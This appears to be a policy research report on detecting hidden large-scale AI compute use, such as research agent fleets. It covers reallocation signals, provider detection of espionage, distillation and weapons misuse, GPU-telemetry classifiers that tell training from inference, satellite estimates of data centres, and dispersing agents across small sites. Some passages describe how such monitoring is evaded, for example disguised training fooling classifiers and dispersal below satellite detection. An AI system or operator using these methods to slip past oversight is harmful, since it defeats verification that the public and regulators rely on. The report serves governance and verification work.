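share of serving chips freed = x × (1 − 1/r)

Moving half the load to a model that needs a quarter of the computing frees 37.5% of the chips. At OpenAI that would be about 360 megawatts, enough for 800,000 agents without experiments. Customers would get as many tokens as before, so the company's published token totals would not change. Some users would notice worse answers, but newer small models are often as good as last year's large ones. Epoch expects everyday users to shift to smaller models anyway if computing gets scarce.

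If the developer does have to lose paying customers, the cost is large but not prohibitive. The 980 racks needed to run 300,000 agents would rent for about $2.5 billion a year at the retail price of $4 per GPU-hour. In 2025 Anthropic took in $4.5 billion of revenue from services that used $2.7 billion of computing. At that ratio, a developer would give up about $4 billion of revenue a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Its rising compute commitments will reduce that, but it could afford to lose $4 billion a year for quite some time.

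Developers also have a motive to shift compute from customers to research. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this should sometimes favor research agents over even profitable customers. Investors may limit this shift, since they can see revenue every quarter but cannot easily judge the value of research. A government that wanted the chips could remove this constraint by paying the company for its lost sales.

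### Limits, prices and withheld models

A company that moves chips from its customers to its own work has to ration the rest, so tighter rate limits are the most direct sign of reallocation. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic capped use during peak hours, and Axios reports that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. An observer who knew only those two facts might suspect Anthropic of reallocating chips.

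A simpler explanation is rapid growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a company growing that fast can easily run short of computing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signalled that he would rather lose customers in the short term than buy too much computing. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* adds another possible cause, which is that capacity under contract may still lack power or permits. When a data centre is late, the company must limit usage, put off new customers or find more expensive chips elsewhere.

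Anthropic encouraged customers to use its models outside peak hours, which is weak evidence against a large hidden fleet of its own agents running around the clock. The company would have little reason to do that if those agents were already using every chip that customers left idle at night. Usage limits that were just as tight at night and on Sundays as at peak hours would be more suspicious.

From 9 October 2026, Google limited people with free accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models they could previously choose. Rijo found no reason for the change in Google's help pages. Reallocation to smaller models would look like this from outside. But Google may have wanted more people to subscribe, and its paying API customers were using over four times as many tokens as a year earlier.

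A developer that suddenly charged more for an unchanged model would normally stand out, because prices have tended to fall even as models improved. GPT-4o cost four to six times less at launch than GPT-4 had. In a shortage, though, Epoch expects the price of tokens from large models to rise, and a market-wide increase would be almost no evidence about any one company. A developer could also hide a reallocation of compute by leaving its prices alone and tightening its usage limits, since it publishes its prices but not the number of requests it refuses.

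A developer may also delay a new model or never release it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

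Keeping a model internal directly increases the slack. Serving a popular new model would take a great many chips, and a company that doesn't release it can use those chips for its own agents, which would then run on the best model in the world. Outsiders also wouldn't see the model's price and speed, their best clues to how much computing it needs.

The people Mills spoke to said models were held back for safety, and independent evidence supports this. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Google at first limited Gemini 4 Carbon to trusted cyber defenders. A company may also hold back an expensive model because it lacks the chips to serve it to everyone. However, a sincere safety decision can have the same result as a reallocation, because a lab that withholds a dangerous model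 may still use it for research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Mills mentions a compromise in which companies could keep the model in-house and sell products built on it, for example in science or mathematics. This would make an observer's job even harder, because the model would have a real commercial load of unknown size and the developer's own agents could run alongside that load.

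The value of any of these signs depends on how often it appears without a reallocation. Suppose an observer starts with a 5% suspicion that a company has moved a large share of its chips, and that such a company would tighten its limits 90% of the time. If only 10% of other companies tighten theirs, seeing new limits raises the suspicion to

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

In a shortage, perhaps 60% of other companies would also tighten their limits, so seeing a company do this raises the probability of hidden work only to about 7%. These probabilities are invented, but a shortage certainly makes tighter limits weaker evidence. Hidden work must then displace someone else's, but the shortage also gives the company a good excuse for every visible consequence.

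Comparing a company's computing with its sales is probably more informative than any single sign. If a developer keeps adding chips while its revenue and traffic stay flat, it must be using the chips for something else. Anthropic showed a mild version of this pattern in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion, more than its compute bill for the whole first half, and Mowshowitz notes that its growth slowed. But it had ordered much of that capacity long before, and it needed chips to train its next models. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. An observer would need several quarters of such figures to rule out a badly timed purchase, and by then a project lasting months could be over.

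### Ordinary companies that look like research fleets

Even a perfect measurement of the serving load would not separate strategic work from commercial work, because many companies now use agents on the scale of a research fleet. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI, or about 24 million per employee per day. AISI's practice network attack took at least 30 million tokens, so the average Meta employee used almost enough each day to attempt it.

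If Meta's employees used 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, they generated an average of about 890,000 output tokens a second over the month. That is more than twice the average rate of the Navier–Stokes run, over a period eight times as long. About 22,000 research agents, each writing 41 tokens a second, would match that rate.

| | Meta's employees | Navier–Stokes run | 300,000 research agents |
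|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second | 890,000 | 410,000 | 12.3 million |
| Duration | 1 month | 88 hours | months |
| Racks, model ten times as demanding as Kimi K2.6 | 71 | 33 | 980 |
| Power | 10 MW | 4 MW | 133 MW |

Fourteen companies that each used as many tokens as Meta would together use as many as the fleet of 300,000 agents. The type of load would also be similar, because programmers' agents and research agents work in much the same way and have prompts of similar length.

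Compute use from office work rises and falls over the day, while a research fleet running around the clock would have a steadier load. This difference is likely to fade as employees leave agents running overnight, and it is already smaller for a company with offices on several continents. An operator could also run a research fleet only during office hours, but it would then need more racks to do the same work.

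Use inside the labs is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. In August, 1,000 such researchers probably needed about 8 megawatts with a demanding model. Growth at that rate cannot last long, but if it lasted until December, four doublings would bring them to 128 megawatts. Ordinary staff with coding tools would then use almost as much inference as the 300,000 agents, a fleet that sounds like a national project.

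## What the company running the model can see

From outside, a research fleet may look just like a large company's coding tools. The company that runs the model has much better evidence, because every request comes from an account and contains a prompt. The provider can therefore easily see a use of AI that is far too small for a satellite to detect.

The cloud host that rents out the chips and the company that sold them can each see less than the provider but more than a satellite. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on interviews with six cloud companies, describes what hosts already record. They log which hardware each customer uses and for how long so they can bill for it, and customers can hardly falsify these records. They track power and network traffic to keep the machines running, and some also track how busy each chip is. They normally cannot inspect a customer's code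 or data, because they design their systems to prevent it.

| Party | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Accounts, payments, internet addresses, timing, prompts and answers | What customers do with the answers |
| Cloud host | Customer's identity, chips and hours used, power, network traffic | Code, prompts and answers |
| Chip seller | Buyer, quantity and delivery | What the chips do after delivery |
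| Outside observer | Buildings, cooling and power supply | Customers and their workloads |

One company can be several of these parties at once. Google designs its own AI chips, owns data centres and runs Gemini on them.

### A spying campaign inside a commercial service

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

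Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The human share appears even smaller in the two examples it gives. In one, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person accounted for about 3 to 4% of the total time. The 10 to 20% that Anthropic's estimate leaves for people probably includes setting up each attack.

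The campaign used very little computing. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second. If it sent five, and each reply was 1,000 tokens long, the model produced 5,000 tokens a second. A model four times as demanding as Kimi K2.6 would need about a sixth of a rack, or 22 kilowatts, to do that. Anthropic's report mentions thousands of requests, at a rate of "multiple operations per second". SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, probably misread this when it put the rate at thousands of requests per second, which would have taken dozens of racks.

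Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

### Rivals copying Claude

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids rivals to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The counts for the three add up to 16.55 million exchanges, an average of about 690 per account, which would hardly stand out for one busy programmer.

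Anthropic could see the pattern only by comparing accounts. It found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts. It matched some request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced other accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for chip export controls, so it has an interest in accusing them. US security agencies have since made the same accusation, though they may have relied partly on evidence from the accusing companies.

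Alibaba's campaign later in 2026 was much bigger, and is the largest copying campaign Anthropic has measured. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, or only 35 a second. If each exchange produced 5,000 output tokens (a guess that allows for long reasoning), the campaign would have occupied about six racks and drawn 0.75 megawatts at its peak.

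### How long the campaigns went unnoticed

Neither of Anthropic's first two accounts gives a start date. SANS reports that Anthropic detected the espionage within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. A 2026 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives approximate dates for the copying. The Standard reports exact dates for Alibaba, citing a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators.

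| Campaign | Exchanges with Claude | Reported start | Anthropic knew by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group | not published | about early September 2025 | mid-September 2025 | up to 2 weeks |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | late 2024 or earlier | 23 February 2026 | over a year |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | mid-2025 or earlier | 23 February 2026 | about 8 months |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | late 2025 | while still under way | a few months at most |
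| Alibaba, first count | over 28.8 million | 22 April 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 7 weeks at most |

The gaps for DeepSeek and Moonshot end on the day Anthropic published its findings, but Anthropic may have known about the copying much earlier. The agencies' dates also cover copying from several US companies and are not very precise. The agencies place DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released after that period.

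Noticing a campaign did not always end it. Anthropic had counted 28.8 million of Alibaba's exchanges by early June. If the rest of the 151 million came afterwards, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million a day for the next eight weeks. Some of the rest may be earlier traffic that Anthropic only later attributed to Alibaba, but Anthropic reports that when it banned one large group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

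The table includes only the cases that Anthropic caught, so typical detection times are probably longer than those listed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows what share of the misuse that was.

### Weapons work in customer accounts

Governments, United Nations panels and private investigators have traditionally uncovered secret weapons work from recovered hardware and public records. A model's provider may see it much earlier. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

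Prompts often don't reveal what the work is for. Two scientists in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, research that could lead to either medicines or weapons, and Anthropic's biological safety filter let most of the work through. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

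A search for software flaws raises the same difficulty. A provider would easily notice a thousand runs looking for a vulnerability in one operating system, at a total cost of under $20,000. But the system's defenders would send the same prompts as an attacker, so the provider has to know who the customer is to tell them apart.

### Telling training from inference

A cloud host can't see the prompts, but it knows the size of a job because it bills for the chips. The 980 racks needed for 300,000 research agents contain about 70,000 GPUs. No host could overlook a customer renting that many, though finding out what the customer does with them is harder.

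To answer a query, a model processes each token in one forward pass, which takes about 2N operations for a model that uses N parameters per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations:

training ≈ 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because it includes a backward pass. The host can't check this ratio directly because it doesn't know how many tokens the chips have processed, but the backward pass also affects how power and memory use change over time.

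*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. In about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Collecting these readings barely slows the chips, whereas an older monitoring tool slowed them by a factor of 13 or more. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% on new kinds of disguised training designed by people who had studied the classifier.

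The largest test used eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. The method also works only if nobody has falsified the readings. A host can trust the readings from its own machines, but a regulator checking a company that owns its own chips would need tamper-resistant hardware.

When hidden training is rare, even a small error rate makes most alarms false. The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are hidden training. The host would catch nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 306 innocent jobs, so only 3% of its alarms would be real. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a 5% error rate may already be too high if the host has to report customers to a regulator. If the host checked only its biggest customers, say 20 of them, it would expect less than one false alarm and could ask any customer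 it flagged for an explanation.

### Research agents, rollouts and customers' agents

The classifier is less useful for strategic inference, because agents and rollouts use only forward passes and so would look like inference to a host.

Rollouts differ from customer traffic in some ways. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, customers' requests arrive unpredictably and go to a model that stays fixed for a long time. In reinforcement learning, the developer controls when batches start, draws tasks repeatedly from the same collection and keeps changing the model.

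A host might notice those changes in its network traffic. *ROSE* (2026), which proposes running rollouts on chips that normally serve customers, describes links of 10 to 200 gigabits a second between training and serving sites. At those speeds, sending all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 would take between 20 seconds and nearly seven minutes. A host that saw such transfers many times a day would have good reason to suspect reinforcement learning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching for changes to the parameters in the chips' memory, and estimates that a method could be ready within three years. It also finds that numerical precision does not reliably distinguish training from inference, because developers also train models at low precision.

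Research agents are harder to identify because they can work for months without changing the model, and they run much like customers' agents. They also produce little network traffic. If each agent writes 41 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, 300,000 agents produce 0.4 gigabits a second in total. The host may see where requests come from, but this may not distinguish a developer's own staff from its customers, because both can reach the model through the same gateway.

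The experiments are a better clue, because a customer that keeps starting and stopping thousands of short training runs beside a steady inference load is probably doing AI research. Agents that only read, think and write don't launch such runs, so a host that cannot read their prompts would have to rely on what the developer told it.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed detecting very large training runs and detecting inference used for cyberattacks as two tasks for this kind of monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari have made good progress towards the first. The second looks much harder, because breaking into a network and testing its defences can put the same load on the chips.

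### Work that no provider sees

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. Kimi K2.6 fits on three GB200 GPUs, and its developer cannot know what people do with their own copies. The chip seller may know who bought the hardware, but a few GPUs are an ordinary purchase.

Anthropic's September report describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's engineering help but left the platform working.

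Providers have the clearest view of uses that need the best closed models. Once an open model can do the same work, anyone with their own chips can run it where no provider can see what they do. A government can also install a closed model on its own machines, as the United States did at Los Alamos, where OpenAI cannot see the queries. Some commercial customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their prompts, which makes later investigation much harder.

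When a developer runs a model for its own research, only the developer has a full view of that work. A cloud host could at least confirm how many chips the developer uses, but a developer with its own data centres has no separate host to confirm this.

### Know-your-customer rules and their critics

Banks have to verify who their customers are and look more closely at risky ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing, and suggested that the duties might also cover technology companies' in-house use. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. That proposal grew out of an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, but newer US rules on remote access to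 chips also require hosts to know who their customers are.

*Governing Through the Cloud* would limit such checks to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That would cover a large fleet of research agents but miss every concentrated use described here, even the Navier–Stokes run at about $6.5 million. Lowering the limit to $20,000 would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses. Checks by the model company make more sense for concentrated uses. Anthropic now argues that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

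The most serious objection to wider monitoring is that prompts contain secrets. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. The requests included surveillance footage from Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic could read this material even though the people who sent it had never chosen to deal with the company. A government that could demand such records could use them to spy on companies, journalists and political opponents.

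Supporters of monitoring reply that a cloud host can learn a lot from billing records and chip readings without reading any content. They would have the host keep detailed records and release them only when the law requires it. They add that frontier workloads belong to a few large companies, while privacy laws mainly protect individuals. This is a good answer for mass uses but a much weaker one for concentrated uses, where the evidence is in the prompts and the accounts of ordinary customers.

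The commercial objection is that even chip readings can reveal a developer's methods, and several of the biggest hosts compete with their customers in AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests secure hardware that would let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as which model it deployed or what type of data it used for training, without revealing the rest. In 2024, hosts still needed further technical development to do this.

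Strict monitoring could also drive customers to providers that monitor less. Common rules would give them less reason to switch. The US agencies want model companies, cloud hosts and resellers to compare what they see, since each may see only part of a campaign. Axios reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, asked Congress for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing this information. But a state that expects a foreign provider to share its prompts has a strong reason to run an open model on its own chips, even if that model is some months behind.

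## New data centres and what they reveal

A government that runs AI on its own chips can keep its prompts from foreign companies, but it still has to house, power and cool the hardware. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large AI data centre usually has rows of cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Outsiders can estimate the capacity of such a site fairly well, but they have much more trouble finding out who uses it and for what.

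### Estimating capacity from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute compiles its public database of AI data centres. Its researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, and then look for it in satellite images. They distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a nearby substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

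The researchers then identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. From that they calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

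One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts of cooling capacity by the industry's standard conversion.

Air-quality permits also help in estimating a site's power supply. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so they need a permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but they increasingly install fewer at the largest AI sites, so counting generators can underestimate the site's power. Gas turbines need permits too. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* mentions that xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2, its Memphis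 site, across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

To convert power into computing, Epoch needs to know the type of chip. If nobody has disclosed it, the researchers infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The number of chips is then

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

where 1.74 covers the other parts of the servers and the equipment around them. With GB200s at 1.2 kilowatts each, 100 megawatts would power about 48,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s.

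### How large the errors are

Epoch expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. In theory the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, because the same equipment can run at different settings. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably understates the model's error, because they had already tuned the model on those figures.

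Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several independent sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

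A factor of 1.4 is small for many purposes but large compared with a fleet of research agents. For a site estimated at 1 gigawatt, it means anything from about 710 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts. The 300,000 agents that need 133 megawatts would fit inside that error three times over on the high side. If the errors at different sites are independent, the relative error of a total over n equal sites is only

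error of the total = error of one site ÷ √n

so an observer who adds up ten such sites has about a third of the relative error. But a wrong assumption about a company's chips would affect all its sites in the same direction, and adding more of them would not help.

The sites that nobody has found are a bigger problem. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing (90% range 30 to 79%). Epoch AI puts the IT power of the database's 96 sites at 15.1 gigawatts. If the rest of the world's AI hardware is about as efficient, it accounts for a further 18 gigawatts, with a range of 4 to 35. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to measure, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

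Epoch's coverage has improved quickly since November 2025, when it included 13 sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing. Its figures are best read as a measure of what anyone can learn from public records and commercial images. An intelligence service should do better, since it has its own satellites and can recruit insiders.

### The largest sites

These were the five largest known AI data centres by IT power in late November 2026. The users and the Malaysian site's projected computing capacity come from Epoch AI's June 2026 data.

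| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Listed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | about 490,000 (projected) | none |

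New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in computing capacity. It has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2, because Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own chips, while SpaceXAI uses Nvidia's at Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These records are growing by factors of 2.3 and 3.3 a year, so the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much computing per megawatt each year. An observer who tracks only megawatts will therefore underestimate computing capacity by more each year, especially capacity for agents.

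An owner can also replace old chips with new ones inside the same building. Vera Rubin produces roughly eleven times as many tokens per kilowatt as GB300s, so a site that switched could run many times more agents without a new building or a bigger power connection. The denser racks might need different cooling, which could be visible from above, but the work would look like ordinary maintenance.

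### Which uses would need new buildings

The new capacity that a use requires is

new capacity = power the use needs − power the operator can free

A company the size of OpenAI can free enough power for every concentrated use, and for 300,000 research agents that only read, think and write. If each agent also has ten GPUs for experiments, the agents need 5.7 gigawatts. If OpenAI has 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, uses half for research and gives all of that half to the agents, it would still need about 3 gigawatts more, or almost three sites the size of New Carlisle. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, those sites would cost over $110 billion.

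A new data centre also has to be finished in time to be useful. Searching 100,000 programs for flaws within a month could take up to 2.8 gigawatts, and nobody can build that much capacity in a month. The operator would have to take chips from other work or search more slowly. A search lasting a year would need at most 230 megawatts. New data centres therefore make sense mainly for mass uses that an operator plans long in advance and expects to continue for years.

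### How much warning construction gives

Published build times vary widely.

| Site | Stage measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Large US sites | Start of construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Horinger, first building (42 MW) | Land clearing to operation | 20 months |
| Huawei's Wuhu site, one building | Construction to full operation | about 18 months |
| DeepSeek's planned site at Ulanqab | First press reports to partial operation | roughly 15 to 20 months |

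The range for American sites comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Its lower end was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch's first entry for that site, from February 2025, shows no working chips, and 13 months later the site had only about half its present computing capacity. In the same article, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and by late November it had 1.1 million. Forecasts of when a site will open are less reliable than measurements of its existing capacity.

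The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites Bloomberg's reports on the Ulanqab site, which is planned to have about 1 gigawatt of capacity and could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. People familiar with the plan disclosed it early. If a project were kept secret, observers might have only the images to rely on.

Observers who photograph a site from the first day may still not recognise it until late. Cleared land could become a warehouse or a car factory, and the cooling units and generators that mark an AI data centre arrive near the end. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives dates for each building at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was structurally complete in February 2025 and operating by June, less than four months later. Another building still needed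 its cooling units and generators in June 2025 and was operating by August 2026. An observer who waited for the cooling equipment would have had between a few months and 14 months of warning, compared with almost two years or more from the first clearing.

Large sites also open in stages, so a mass use can start long before the whole site is ready. Colossus 2 had no working chips in Epoch's first entry, but eight months later, in October 2025, it had about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the roughly 176,000 needed to run 300,000 agents on GB300 racks without experiments. A developer that builds that quickly could start running the agents within a year of breaking ground, even if the experiments had to wait for later buildings.

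Once the building is finished, observers can look for signs that it is running. At Horinger, Epoch's researchers saw water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around fans that had moved while the satellite was taking the image. Cars parked outside another building were a further clue. These signs show roughly when operations began but are a much less precise guide to how heavily the chips are used. Large AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, a range of 200 megawatts for a 1-gigawatt site.

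### Capacity without purpose

Even a perfect count of a site's chips would not show whether they were serving customers or running research agents. Epoch's researchers say they sometimes don't know who uses a site, or how much of it they use, because cloud companies often keep their contracts with AI developers secret.

The owner's name does not reliably show who uses a data centre. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 but rents it to a competitor, Anthropic. Photographs would not have shown the change of tenant. Epoch lists no user for DayOne Nusajaya, the fifth-largest site in the world.

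Companies sometimes reveal what a site is for. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. The chips would answer users' requests and, for now, would not train models. 160,000 of them would equal about 78,000 H100s by the performance figures Epoch uses for Horinger, nearly as many as the whole Horinger site has today. If the report is right, DeepSeek is building mainly for inference. But running its own research agents would also be inference, and DeepSeek could switch the chips from customers to agents at any time after the site opens.

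The pace of commercial construction makes a new data centre's purpose even harder to guess. In 2023 an AI site of several hundred megawatts would have been extraordinary, and governments would have asked what it was for. Today a private company can build one, so nobody has to look for a military explanation. A 690-megawatt site, enough to run 300,000 agents and give each one a GPU for experiments, would now be only the fourth-largest in the world. If the ten-month trend continues, such a site will be a third the size of the largest by autumn 2027.

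Companies also often change their construction schedules for commercial reasons. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, and someone who had read the first plans as preparation for a huge AI project might have mistaken the pause for the end of that project.

### Spreading inference over many small sites

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on the same parameters and exchange updates constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. Agents doing inference mostly work independently and exchange little data, and even a large model fits in one rack, so the racks can be in different cities.

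An operator could therefore split the 980 racks needed for 300,000 agents across 100 sites, each holding about ten racks and using about 1.3 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres could take ten racks without adding cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch tends to miss sites below 100 megawatts, and each of these would be far smaller than that.

Dispersal increases the chance that somebody finds at least part of the fleet. If observers have a chance q of noticing each of n sites, and the sites are independent, then

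chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, they would find at least one of ten sites 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 sites more than 99% of the time. But on average they would find only 5% of the racks. Ten racks in a rented room are unremarkable, so they would probably not realise what they had found. Dispersal is a greater risk if an insider at any site could reveal the whole project, or if the same company name appears on all the leases.

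An operator that split its agents among many small sites would lose some advantages of a large one. Guards can protect one campus more easily than 100 rented rooms, and every extra site with a copy of the model's parameters is another place where a spy could steal them. Agents at one large site can also share spare racks, while 100 small sites would each need their own. Cooling may also use more power. If the operator moved from a site with Epoch's peak PUE of 1.2 to ordinary ones at 1.4, the fleet's total power would rise from 160 to 186 megawatts.

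Experiments are harder to disperse than agents, particularly large experiments that test ideas at close to the scale of a real training run. A developer could scatter its agents and still need a large campus for these experiments. Smaller experiments can fit in a single rack, so how much of an automated research programme a developer could disperse depends on how many of its experiments are that small. There is little public evidence on this.

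### Horinger and the Chinese chip stock

A 133-megawatt fleet would be hard to spot among commercial data centres in the United States. It would take up a much larger share of China's AI chips than of America's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and chip-sales estimates to measure one of China's largest AI sites.

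The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye concluded its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four buildings that appeared complete, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three were already operating, and Epoch expects the fourth to start in December 2026. About 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied, so Epoch counts 170 megawatts for the three operating buildings.

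Cottier and Bye estimate that these three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together match the processing performance of 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of Colossus 2's total. Measured by power alone, Horinger would be 18% of the size of Colossus 2, but each megawatt at Horinger supports only about 480 H100-equivalents, well under half as many as at Colossus 2. The 90% range for Horinger's computing, 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, is much wider than Epoch's usual error for power, probably because the researchers had to infer which chips were in the racks.

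The next table shows how much of various chip stocks 300,000 agents without experiments would use. It assumes the fleet needs the processing performance of 980 GB300 racks, or 176,000 H100-equivalents.

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Share the agents would use |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, late 2026 | 81,000 | 220% |
| All Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 690,000 | 26% |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.1 million | 16% |
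| All AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | about 20 million | 0.9% |

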